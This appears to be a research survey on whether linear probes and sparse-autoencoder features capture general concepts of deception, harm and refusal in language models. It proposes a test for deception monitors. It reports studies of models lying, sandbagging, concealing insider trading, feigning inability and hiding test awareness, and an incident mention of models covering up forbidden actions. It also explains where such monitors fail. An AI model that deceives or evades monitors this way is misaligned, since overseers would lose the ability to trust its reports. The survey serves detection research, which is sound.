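Even the ordinary TopK SAE produced sensible hierarchies, in which children were usually more specific than their parents and siblings resembled each other. Most of the hierarchies had essentially two levels. The main exception was the Matryoshka design with nested sparsity. In one of its hierarchies, a general bird feature had a chicken feature below it, which had features for roosters, hens and eggs below it. But some of this depth may be repetition, because about 1,700 of its features fired together with a sibling on more than half of the images where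 either fired. Features also became clearly more specific only between the first and second levels.

The test found no hierarchy for matching pursuit partly because it detects only features that fire together. When Grandien and colleagues instead linked features by a form of cosine similarity, they found a hierarchy. But the child feature's images were more alike than the parent's in only 3 percent of the links, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. In the human-built ImageNet hierarchy, the figure was 94 percent.

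The hierarchical SAE had a similar problem, with a figure close to zero on CLIP. Its parents and children fired together consistently, as the design requires, but many children responded to images with nothing obvious in common. For example, one parent responded to scenes of the environment and pollution, but its children had no clear connection to that theme. Imposing a hierarchy therefore made the features fire together without making them related in meaning. This version had only 361 top-level features, compared with about 16,000 in Muchane and colleagues' largest, so the result does not show that their text hierarchy has the same problem.

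Grandien and colleagues also found "soft absorption", in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. Parent and child strengths rose together on average, but in every kind of SAE with a hierarchy, the correlation was negative for a substantial number of parents. *A is for Absorption* had shown a simpler version in artificial data, where the general feature dropped from 1.00 to 0.67. Matryoshka training reduced ordinary absorption but did not reliably reduce soft absorption. If text features behave the same way, a monitor that raises an alarm when a general deception feature passes a threshold could miss some of the clearest forgeries, because a strong forgery feature might weaken the general one.

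Some of the links reflected a shared word rather than a shared concept. One parent feature in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, apparently because English uses "pool" for all of them. The feature passed the co-activation test because "pool" has several senses, which is also why "capital" had failed Geffet and Dagan's inclusion test.

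Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent parents and children could be more useful than a sparser one without them. They also propose fixing the upper levels of a hierarchy in advance and learning the lower ones during training. For a concept like deception, researchers would then have to supply the general category themselves and decide which cases belong to it.

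## Probes and features for deception, harm and refusal, 2023–2026

In studies of deception, harm and refusal, researchers usually choose a category, label texts as, for example, deceptive or honest, and look for a direction in the activations that separates the two groups. That direction may represent the general concept, the one kind of case in the training data, or something that usually accompanies the concept, such as an instruction to lie. Hypernymy researchers faced similar ambiguities, but these studies present their results in other terms, so the parallels below are inferences.

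### Truth across kinds of statement

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared a model's activations for true and false statements. A simple probe for truth subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the difference as a direction. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that these probes transferred across some factual domains. This transfer suggested that models might have a general direction for truth.

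*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) describes how later results conflicted. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. A probe could fail this way if it had learned which subjects and predicates go together, much as BERT favoured "bird" after "A robin is not a". Azizian and colleagues found that truth directions from different tasks were nearly perpendicular. Liu and colleagues found that probes trained on a single data set lost about 25 percent in accuracy on new data, while those trained on more than 40 data sets transferred well.

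To test transfer more systematically, Ying and colleagues collected five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgments. They also built two sets of lies:

- In the sycophantic set, the model first answers a science or mathematics question correctly by its own lights. It then sees a user with a PhD who prefers another answer, and switches to that answer.
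- In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement counts as a lie here, because the user expects a false one.

On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four. On both sets of lies, they had an AUROC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which means they mostly ranked those statements backwards. Labelling partly explains this failure. Someone who is told to lie and tells the truth is arguably disobedient rather than dishonest, and a probe for literal truth should contradict the labels. The failure on the sycophantic set is more worrying, because giving up an answer to please a user is a plausible kind of dishonesty.

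### What training on every kind can hide

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds together, it did well on all of them. They conclude that a general direction exists even though probes trained on one kind may fail to find it. But a direction can work on every kind without representing anything they share. Suppose forgeries raise the first of four coordinates by 3, white lies raise the second, staged photographs raise the third and hoaxes raise the fourth:

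| Direction | Forgery | White lie | Staged photograph | Hoax | Honest text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on forgeries: (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on the first three: (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The second direction looks general until it is tested on a hoax. Ravichander and colleagues' network showed the same pattern with is-a pairs, doing well on new members of familiar categories but poorly on new categories. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a combination of domain-specific ones. The good transfer among the five kinds of statement rules out the extreme version of this idea for those kinds, but the results on sycophantic lies fit it fairly well.

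They then tried to separate general directions from specific ones. They trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what remained, as Roller and Erk had done with word vectors. The first general direction was between 85 and 100 percent accurate, depending on the domain. After removing several general directions, they trained a separate probe on each domain. Each probe still worked well on its own domain but fell to near chance on the others. In further tests, they found directions that worked on some groups of domains and not on others. This resembles the domain-specific maps from hyponyms to hypernyms, except that here general, intermediate and specific directions all appear in one model.

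The angle between two probes can predict how well they transfer, but only if it is measured with a suitable inner product. The ordinary cosine explained 56 percent of the variation in transfer, while a version that gives more weight to dimensions along which the test activations vary more explained 98 percent. For example, the directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92. If the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second only 0.001, the weighted cosine is 0.95, because the second coordinate, on which the probes disagree, hardly affects their outputs. Nearly perpendicular probes are therefore weak evidence of separate concepts. The right angles in Park and colleagues' work similarly depended on their choice of coordinates.

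Training a model to be an assistant can also change how these kinds of statement relate. Probes trained on four of the kinds, excluding ethics, scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Researchers can't assume that a general direction found in one version of a model covers the same cases in another.

Ying and colleagues also tested steering on 1,024 factual questions with a smaller Llama model. Domain-specific directions increased the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds by about 5 percent. The general direction lowered the odds by about 7 percent. One reason may be that it includes sycophancy, which has little to do with factual questions. The sycophancy direction lowered the odds even more. These effects are too small to show that either type of direction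 much influences the model's answers.

### Deception or an instruction to deceive

Truth probes look at whether a statement is false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, instead looked for an intention to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, or a deceptive one.
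2. Supply the same factual statement as its reply in both cases.
3. Leave out the last five tokens, so the probe sees "The blue whale is the" but not whether the statement turns out true.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict which instruction the model received.

The probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on scenarios in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a test. Those scenarios look very different from statements about whales, so the transfer was impressive. But the probe also flagged some completely honest replies, and in later tests it often flagged fiction and role-play. The deceptive training examples all involved pretending to be a deceptive person, so the probe may have partly learned to detect pretending.

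This resembles how the classifiers learned typical category words, except that the cue here is a role in the prompt rather than a word like "animal". In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. It answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

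*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) finds similar instability in three probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work. One trained on role-play scored between 0.393 and 0.941, depending on the condition. Another, which compares the activations for "Yes" and "No" as answers to "Are you being deceptive?", scored between 0.000 and 0.956. The study proposes a probe trained on simple facts, such as the locations of cities, with answers that conflict with the instructions. Like pairing "rifle" with "animal", this stops the easy cue from predicting the label.

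*Rift* shows why perfect transfer can also be uninformative. A probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, perfectly separated lies from honest answers on other subjects, such as science. But all the lies used the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned its surface structure. Testing on a new subject doesn't show whether the probe recognises other kinds of deception, just as testing on a new word doesn't show whether a hypernymy classifier compares both words in a pair.

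### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested kinds of deception directly. They took 16 from a 1991 book on human performance, including white lies, forgery, bluffing and concealment, and had a language model write an honest and a dishonest instruction for each. They trained a probe on every pair of instructions, using activations from a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and tested the probes on ten sets of the model's own replies. The table compares Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' general instructions with the best of the specific ones for each set:

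| Test set, AUROC | General instructions | Best specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Lying openly in a persuasion game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating an earlier lie about known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average over all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

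The general probe scored 0.374, which means it tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, averaged only 0.721. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each test set and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations clearly contained information that separated honest replies from deceptive ones, but that information differed between sets, or at least no single probe captured it across them. Hypernymy classifiers' scores had fallen similarly when their test words did not appear in training.

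The last column is too optimistic, because the probe that scores best on a test set does so partly by luck. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each set, it was also the best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. On new examples they generated for each of the 16 kinds of deception, the matching probe was among the top three for 8 kinds, compared with about three expected by chance, and it beat the general probe for 12. But many probes did well on the same examples, especially those of evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests they share a signal for deception in general.

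The choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in the probes' scores, and the choice of training facts explained only 2.5 percent. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect intent instead of content, but the result is equally consistent with probes that detect the type of instruction. BERT's answers about hypernyms also depended heavily on the prompt, and researchers could not always tell whether a change in the answers reflected BERT's knowledge or the prompt's phrasing.

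The probes for white lies, forgery, evasion, exaggeration, tricks and false alarms gave closely correlated scores and formed one group. Counterfeiting was in a group by itself, though most people would put it next to forgery. The forgery probe was trained on facts about the world under an instruction concerning forgery, not on forged documents, so the grouping may depend on how the instructions were worded. Correlation is also symmetric, like cosine similarity, so it can't show whether white lies and forgery are siblings under a general concept of deception.

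Together, the tests support partly shared directions for groups of deceptions more than one direction for all of them. They do not rule out a general direction, because each probe also picked up features of its training examples.

### Harm and the refusal that goes with it

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, so harm and refusal usually occur together. A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests could therefore represent either. Hypernymy research had the same problem with word frequency, because general words tend to be common.

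*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 study, distinguishes harmfulness from refusal by examining harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, activations for these cases grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens that precede the reply, they grouped by whether the model refused.

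That grouping alone could mean that the model had misjudged the requests it handled wrongly. The study therefore asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harm direction changed its answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Adding either direction could make the model refuse the original request, so refusals alone would not have distinguished the two.

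Two later studies using other methods found a similar separation between harm and refusal. *HARC* (2026) found that the cosine between the two directions varied with depth and that they diverged most in the late layers of a Llama model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model and found that the change accompanying refusal was almost perpendicular to the harm direction in every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10. In a middle layer, the harm directions for English and several Indian languages had an average cosine of about 0.90. By that layer, a probe's accuracy at identifying the language of the text had fallen from 99.6 to 40 percent, so much of the difference between languages had disappeared.

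This is good evidence that the harm direction doesn't depend on the words of one language. It is weaker evidence that the direction generalizes across kinds of harm, because a request for help with fraud involves the same kind of harm in Hindi and English. The 2025 study found that harm directions can vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions vary less. A refusal probe might therefore look like a more general harm detector than a probe that actually detects harm, because the model responds to many harms in the same way.

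Models also retain information about the specific kind of harm. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear classifier to predict ten harm categories from the activation at the last token of a prompt. The AUROC ranged from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for hate. All the prompts were harmful, so the classifier could not succeed by detecting harm in general. But it might have recognised topics typical of each category. Its success also doesn't show that the model places harassment and hate under a common concept, because a classifier can tell siblings apart without representing their parent.

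### One refusal direction, several, or a cone

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled whether models refused harmful requests. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extended this work to refusals unrelated to safety, such as declining requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. They defined 11 categories and computed a direction for each by subtracting the average activation for ordinary requests from the average for requests the model should decline.

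The directions for different kinds of refusal typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for refusals based on safety or content policy were more similar to each other than to directions for refusals caused by missing information or abilities. Joad and colleagues interpret the directions as distinct but structured.

Most of the directions were computed using the same pool of ordinary requests, which can raise the cosines between them. Let a and b be the averages for two kinds of refusal and c the average for ordinary requests, all measured from a common centre. If the three are perpendicular and have length 1, the two kinds of refusal have nothing in common. The inner product of a − c and b − c is still 1, and each has a length of √2, so their cosine is 0.5. A typical cosine of 0.5 is therefore possible without any shared refusal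 component. Overlapping word lists caused a similar problem in tests of category geometry. However, the shared pool can't explain why the safety refusals grouped together.

In the steering experiments, adding any of the directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, at broadly similar rates. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for more information. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. Among the sparse autoencoder features active just before the reply, they found a core shared across categories and other features specific to certain topics or styles. The evidence is consistent with a general refusal behaviour that several distinct representations can trigger. The steering result also resembles the edits that changed a person's grandparent category more often than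 the parent category, because a broad change in output doesn't require a precise change in the underlying category.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found more than one direction even for harmful requests alone. They searched for sets of perpendicular vectors b₁, b₂ and so on, such that every combination of the following form also controlled refusal:

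direction = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below 0

Such combinations fill a cone. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and larger models seemed to support more dimensions. They suggest this may be because larger models have longer activation vectors, which leave more room for distinct directions.

An entailment cone used for WordNet contains the hyponyms of a concept. These refusal cones don't describe a hierarchy like that, because no part of a refusal cone belongs to a particular kind of request. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions for the same target replies, which they note may have limited how much the directions could differ.

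Wollschläger and colleagues also found that perpendicular directions can affect each other. Even if two directions have an inner product of 0 in one layer, changing the activation along one can alter how strongly the other appears in later layers, because the computation in between isn't linear. They therefore looked for directions that left each other unchanged throughout the network, and found several that still influenced refusal. This is a stricter test of separateness than a right angle, which even nonsense categories can produce.

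A model may refuse because it lacks knowledge or because a request is unsafe, and these refusals may have something in common. Galeone and colleagues (2026), cited in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found that the direction for recognising a subject was perpendicular to the one for refusing to answer questions about it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the two types using 213 matched sets of prompts. In every layer, the activations for the two refused prompts were less alike than those for the two control prompts, so shared wording is unlikely to explain a refusal direction common to both types.

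### Sparse features labelled as deception

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might avoid some of these problems because they learn features before anyone chooses a category. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) looked for the SAE features whose activity differed most between truthful and deceptive instructions. Among the clearest, one in layer 16 was active almost only under truthful instructions, and one in layer 32 almost only under deceptive ones.

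The study gives such features the suitably cautious name "deception-associated". It selected them because they differed between the two kinds of instruction, so they may represent the instructions instead of the lying, much as the typical-word classifiers detected common hypernyms instead of the is-a relation.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested features that already had automatic labels related to deception, including "tactical deception and misdirection methods". A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played a game in which it lied about which faction it belonged to. The study adjusted the features to see if the lying would stop, but the model kept lying whether they were turned down or up. The study suggests that the labels may be wrong, or that the SAE may not capture the mechanism behind the lies.

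A third possibility is that the labels correctly describe texts about deception, but the model doesn't use the same representation to recognise a passage on misdirection as it does when it lies. Absorption could also leave a general feature inactive on this kind of lie. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a feature's name is poor evidence of what it will do.

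### Comparing sparse and ordinary probes on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE features with ordinary linear probes for detecting harmful intent. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE features to generalise better, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other data sets. Some harmful prompts were disguised with added text, and some harmless ones contained harmful-looking text with an innocent task, such as repeating it in capital letters. The disguises and innocent tasks in the test differed from those in training. The innocent tasks lower the score of a classifier that reacts to typical words, as do the mismatched pairs that Shwartz and colleagues added to BLESS.

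The ordinary probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A probe using around 20 features fitted the training data well but did clearly worse on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost some information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on the new ones. They also considered that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAEs had failed to learn those concepts cleanly. Feature absorption could contribute to such a failure, but the experiment did not test for it.

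The SAEs were more useful for finding faults in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The question mark was a misleading cue, as the word "animal" was in the hypernymy data. The team removed this cue and others before training the final probes, so the ordinary probe's success partly depended on the SAEs.

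Even a probe with a near-perfect score may not have found a general direction for harm, because the test held out data sets and disguises but not whole kinds of harm. The probe could combine separate cues for violence, fraud and drugs, as in the example with forgeries and white lies, and miss a kind of harm that was absent from training.

### How laboratories use these tools now

After this comparison and similar results elsewhere, the DeepMind team gave basic SAE research a lower priority but kept using SAEs to explore data and unexpected behaviour. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change. The team would work on specific safety problems and judge its methods by measurable results, rather than try to reverse-engineer models completely.

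Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team also now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop and use monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

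Some of Anthropic's newer tools describe activations in words instead of scoring them along a chosen direction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a text description and another to reconstruct the activation from that text. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases with independent methods because the training directly rewards accurate reconstruction but not faithful explanation.

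With descriptions, nobody has to choose the category beforehand, but someone still has to decide which ones count as deception. A tool might describe a model as "inventing an invoice number" without using any general term, much as people say that a dog barks and rarely that an animal does. A search for "deception" would miss that description, so the monitor would need another way to recognise it as a case of deception.

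## Testing a candidate for a general safety concept

Suppose a research team has two candidates for a general concept of deception in a language model. One is a direction from a linear probe, and the other is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature labeled "deception". The test below combines methods from the earlier work on hypernyms, probes and features. The numbers in its worked examples are invented. No published study appears to have run the whole test, but several have run parts of it.

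The team first has to decide whether to detect deception by the model or deception in texts the model reads, because a candidate that works for one may not work for the other. The examples here concern the model's own replies.

### Choosing the cases

A taxonomy helps the team avoid testing only the most obvious kind of deception. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, classify deception by how it works and what it is about. A model can fabricate something, omit something, or mislead with a true statement, and it can do so about the world, its sources or its own abilities, among other things. Four kinds from this scheme are enough for a small test. In these examples, a model is helping to sell a house with a leaking roof:

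| Kind | Deceptive reply | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The model has read about the leak but says the roof is sound. | The model's only document wrongly describes the roof as sound, and it repeats this. |
| Misleading omission | It lists recent repairs and leaves out the leak. | It leaves out the leak because the buyer has just mentioned it. |
| Forged evidence | It invents an inspection report and cites it to the buyer. | It writes an inspection report for a short story. |
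| Feigned inability | It says it can't open the survey, although it can. | It says it can't open a survey file that really is damaged. |

The near misses serve the same purpose as siblings in a hypernymy test. Sarcasm is another useful near miss, since "Oh, the roof is perfect" can be a lie or a sarcastic remark about a roof that is obviously leaking. Natarajan and colleagues included seven controls of this sort, including jokes, role-play and hallucination. The probes they trained on these controls gave similar scores to one another and formed a separate group from the deception probes, so the deception probes were not just detecting any unusual instruction.

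To tell a lie from an honest error, researchers have to know what the model believes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models each question neutrally and then again under pressure, such as a role that gave them a reason to lie. They treated a second answer that contradicted the first as a possible lie. A stronger model then reviewed the cases, which changed about 25 percent of the labels overall and 46 percent in cases where models favour their own earlier answers. Some of a probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be due to wrong labels.

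### Holding out whole kinds

The team trains the probe on three of the four kinds of deception, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this until it has tested the probe on each kind. This works like a lexical split, but it separates kinds of deception instead of words.

Hopkins and colleagues ran the closest published version of this step. Their detectors were Gemma 3 models fine-tuned to judge whether they had lied, rather than probes. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. On other kinds, AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Training on false denials of one ability helped detect deliberately bad chess moves, but detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught deliberate underperformance. Surface similarity between two settings predicted transfer better than the categories of lie did.

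Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, did a similar test with probes. They trained them on direct lies and tested them on four other kinds of deception by a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters:

| AUROC | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same kind, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows a user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
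| Giving wrong answers on hazardous subjects | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The probes in the last column had an extra advantage because they read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive. Their results still show that false denials of hazardous knowledge can be distinguished from honest replies using the model's activations. The probes trained on direct lies ranked those denials as more honest than the honest replies, possibly because a false "I don't know how to do that" resembles an ordinary, honest refusal. Reversing the probe's sign would correct the ranking in this row but make it wrong in the first row.

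The team should also vary what leads the model to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* trained a probe to sort replies into fabrications, omissions and honest answers, using replies from a Llama model that had been told which kind to produce. When the model deceived without being told to, the probe recognised only 16 percent of the fabrications and 39 percent of the omissions. A probe trained on spontaneous deception recognised at least 92 percent of each kind of instructed deception.

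### Relatedness, generality and membership

A single score can hide which question a candidate has answered, so the team needs three comparisons. Comparing familiar kinds of deception with random text tests relatedness. Comparing the held-out kind with random text tests generality, because a candidate that only represents lies should fail there. Comparing the held-out kind with its near misses tests membership. Two invented probes show how the results can differ:

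| AUROC | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds against random text | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Held-out kind against random text | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Held-out kind against near misses | 0.54 | 0.85 |

Probe B is the better candidate, although Probe A looks better until the last row. Probe A may have learned to recognise situations in which someone could be deceived, such as sales and inspections. That category is related to deception and at least as broad, but it also includes honest sales. A less careful test would have ruled out Probe B because of its lower scores on random text.

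### Computing inclusion for the feature

For the SAE feature, the team can measure inclusion of cases as the share of tokens from each kind of deception on which the feature fires. The last two columns divide that share by two possible overall firing rates, which gives the feature's lift:

| Type of reply | Tokens | Feature fires on | Share | Lift, overall rate 5% | Lift, overall rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
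| Lie | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 18 | 3 |
| Misleading omission | 100 | 35 | 0.35 | 7 | 1.2 |
| Fiction | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 6 | 1 |

The feature fires on most lies but only about a third of omissions. Whether 0.35 is a high rate for omissions depends on how often the feature fires overall. If it fires on 5 percent of all tokens, it fires on omissions seven times as often as chance predicts. If it fires on 30 percent, the result for omissions is close to chance. At that rate, a feature unrelated to omissions would fire on 35 or more of 100 independent tokens about one time in six. Tokens from the same reply are not independent, so the evidence is even weaker.

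A high lift is not enough either, as the row for fiction shows. At an overall rate of 5 percent, the feature has a lift of 7 for omissions but also a lift of 6 for fiction, so it barely distinguishes omissions from fiction.

Omissions also make it hard to decide which tokens to count. A lie about the roof contains false words, but when a list of repairs omits the leak, no particular word is the deceptive one. One solution is to count whole replies and check whether the feature fires anywhere in each. The deceptive and honest replies should then be about the same length, because longer replies give the feature more chances to fire.

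### Steering with both candidates

Next, the team tests whether changing the candidate changes what the model does. It subtracts the direction, or turns the feature down, on prompts that usually lead to each kind of deception, and counts how many replies become honest. It then repeats this with random directions of the same length. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, subtracting a direction for instructed fabrication made about 97 percent of spontaneous fabrications honest, but random directions did the same for 35 percent on average. Both figures are rough because there were few spontaneous fabrications to test. Without the random directions, a candidate with no specific effect on deception could have seemed to prevent about a third of the fabrications.

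If subtracting the direction also stops the model from writing near misses, such as an inspection report for a short story, the direction may control invention in general.

Researchers can also use steering to find candidates. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) used transcoders, which are related to SAEs and approximate a layer's computation using sparse features. It changed one feature at a time and kept those whose change made the model reveal a secret key it had withheld, or withhold one it had revealed. This produced 112 "deception features" instead of one. A model that openly refuses to reveal a key hasn't deceived anyone, so some of these features may represent secrecy or obedience.

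### What each failure looks like

A probe that has learned only the words typical of deception distinguishes deceptive replies well from random text but poorly from near misses, and it misses deception described in neutral words. The team should retrain it on pairs of deceptive and honest replies that use the same words. If its score on new near misses stays close to 0.5, the probe had probably found only the words.

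When a general feature does not fire on one kind of deception, as with the 65 omission tokens in the example, the cause may be feature absorption. The team can check which other features fire on those tokens and whether their decoder vectors contain part of the deception direction. If an "omission" feature's vector does, and turning that feature down makes the replies more open, then the SAE has probably split the concept, and a monitor should use both features. If no feature represents the missing part but a probe on the original activations still works, the SAE has probably lost the information. If the probe also fails, the general feature may correctly represent a narrower concept, such as saying something false.

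It is less clear how to fix a direction that works for only one kind of deception. Training on more kinds did not help Hopkins and colleagues' detectors with new kinds. In Moustafa and colleagues' tests, a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best training set. Switching from ordinary activations to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did not help either. On a Gemma model, logistic regression scored 0.67 with both on the model's lies about itself. On the model's denials of hazardous knowledge, it scored 0.31 with SAE features and 0.35 with ordinary activations.

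*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports a more promising approach, which reduces a Llama model's activations to a few of the directions along which the training examples varied most. With the right few, probes did nearly as well on three new data sets as probes trained on those data sets. A language model could identify some of the useful directions by reading the texts that scored highest and lowest along each one. The team could try this on its held-out kind, as long as it chooses the directions before looking at the test scores. If that fails too, the team can use a separate probe for each kind, as Natarajan and colleagues recommend, but it will then have no reason to expect those probes to catch a kind nobody listed.

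Finally, the team may be able to read a concept but not steer with it. In that case, the probe passes every comparison, but subtracting its direction has no more effect than subtracting a random one. Before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept, the team should try directions from other tokens and layers. In the Llama model, directions from the last token of the prompt were the best for steering, even though a probe there could hardly detect spontaneous deception (its balanced accuracy was 0.53, and guessing gives 0.50). Probes worked best on the reply. If no direction works, the probe can still serve as a monitor, as Ying and colleagues suggest for their general truth direction.

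### The lack of an agreed answer key

The most serious problem with the test is that the labels might be wrong, which better probes cannot fix. If a candidate for "deception" fails to respond to omissions, the mistake might be in labeling omissions as deception. A candidate for "animal" that fails to respond to dogs is wrong, because WordNet classifies dogs as animals and almost everyone agrees.

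Even the link between lying and deception is in dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), no definition of lying is universally accepted. The traditional one requires a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants someone else to believe. It excludes omissions, because they involve no statement. Some philosophers argue that a lie needs no intention to deceive, which would mean that not every lie is a deception. On their view, a frightened witness who gives false testimony in court is lying even if they don't intend anyone to believe it.

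Published taxonomies also differ on whether the near misses count as deception. Natarajan and colleagues used hallucination as a control, but Shi and colleagues count it as deception because they include any output that systematically creates false beliefs, whatever caused it. Natarajan and colleagues took their 16 kinds from the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), which describes a study by Hopper and Bell in which 180 students sorted 46 words related to deception. The researchers found six groups, one of which was fictions. Whether a probe should respond to short stories therefore depends on the taxonomy.

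People's judgements also vary by degree. The same book describes a study by Coleman and Kay, who asked 67 people about a character on his way to a pool hall. He tells his mother he is "going by the candy store". He expects to pass it, but the shop has moved. 58 percent called the statement a lie and 37 percent did not. Ratings like those in HyperLex would preserve that disagreement, which a yes-or-no label would hide.

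Some cases are clear despite these disputes. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* argues that reasonable definitions of lying differ only within a limited range and agree on some conditions. A seller who knows about a leak and denies it to get a higher price is lying under any of these definitions. The team could therefore divide its cases into clear deceptions, clear non-deceptions and disputed cases, and report the disputed ones separately. A candidate that fails on the clear cases is poor under any reasonable definition, but one that differs from the team's labels only on disputed cases may just reflect a different definition.

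Published taxonomies are most useful for finding cases that a test leaves out. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test fabrication, but only 18 percent test omission, and only three touch on true statements that mislead. A probe could do well on most of these benchmarks and still miss a model that misleads people without saying anything false. But a taxonomy can't show that its list is complete, and Shi and colleagues don't claim that theirs is. It also can't show that a model represents deception using the same categories. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that their categories may not match anything their models represent.

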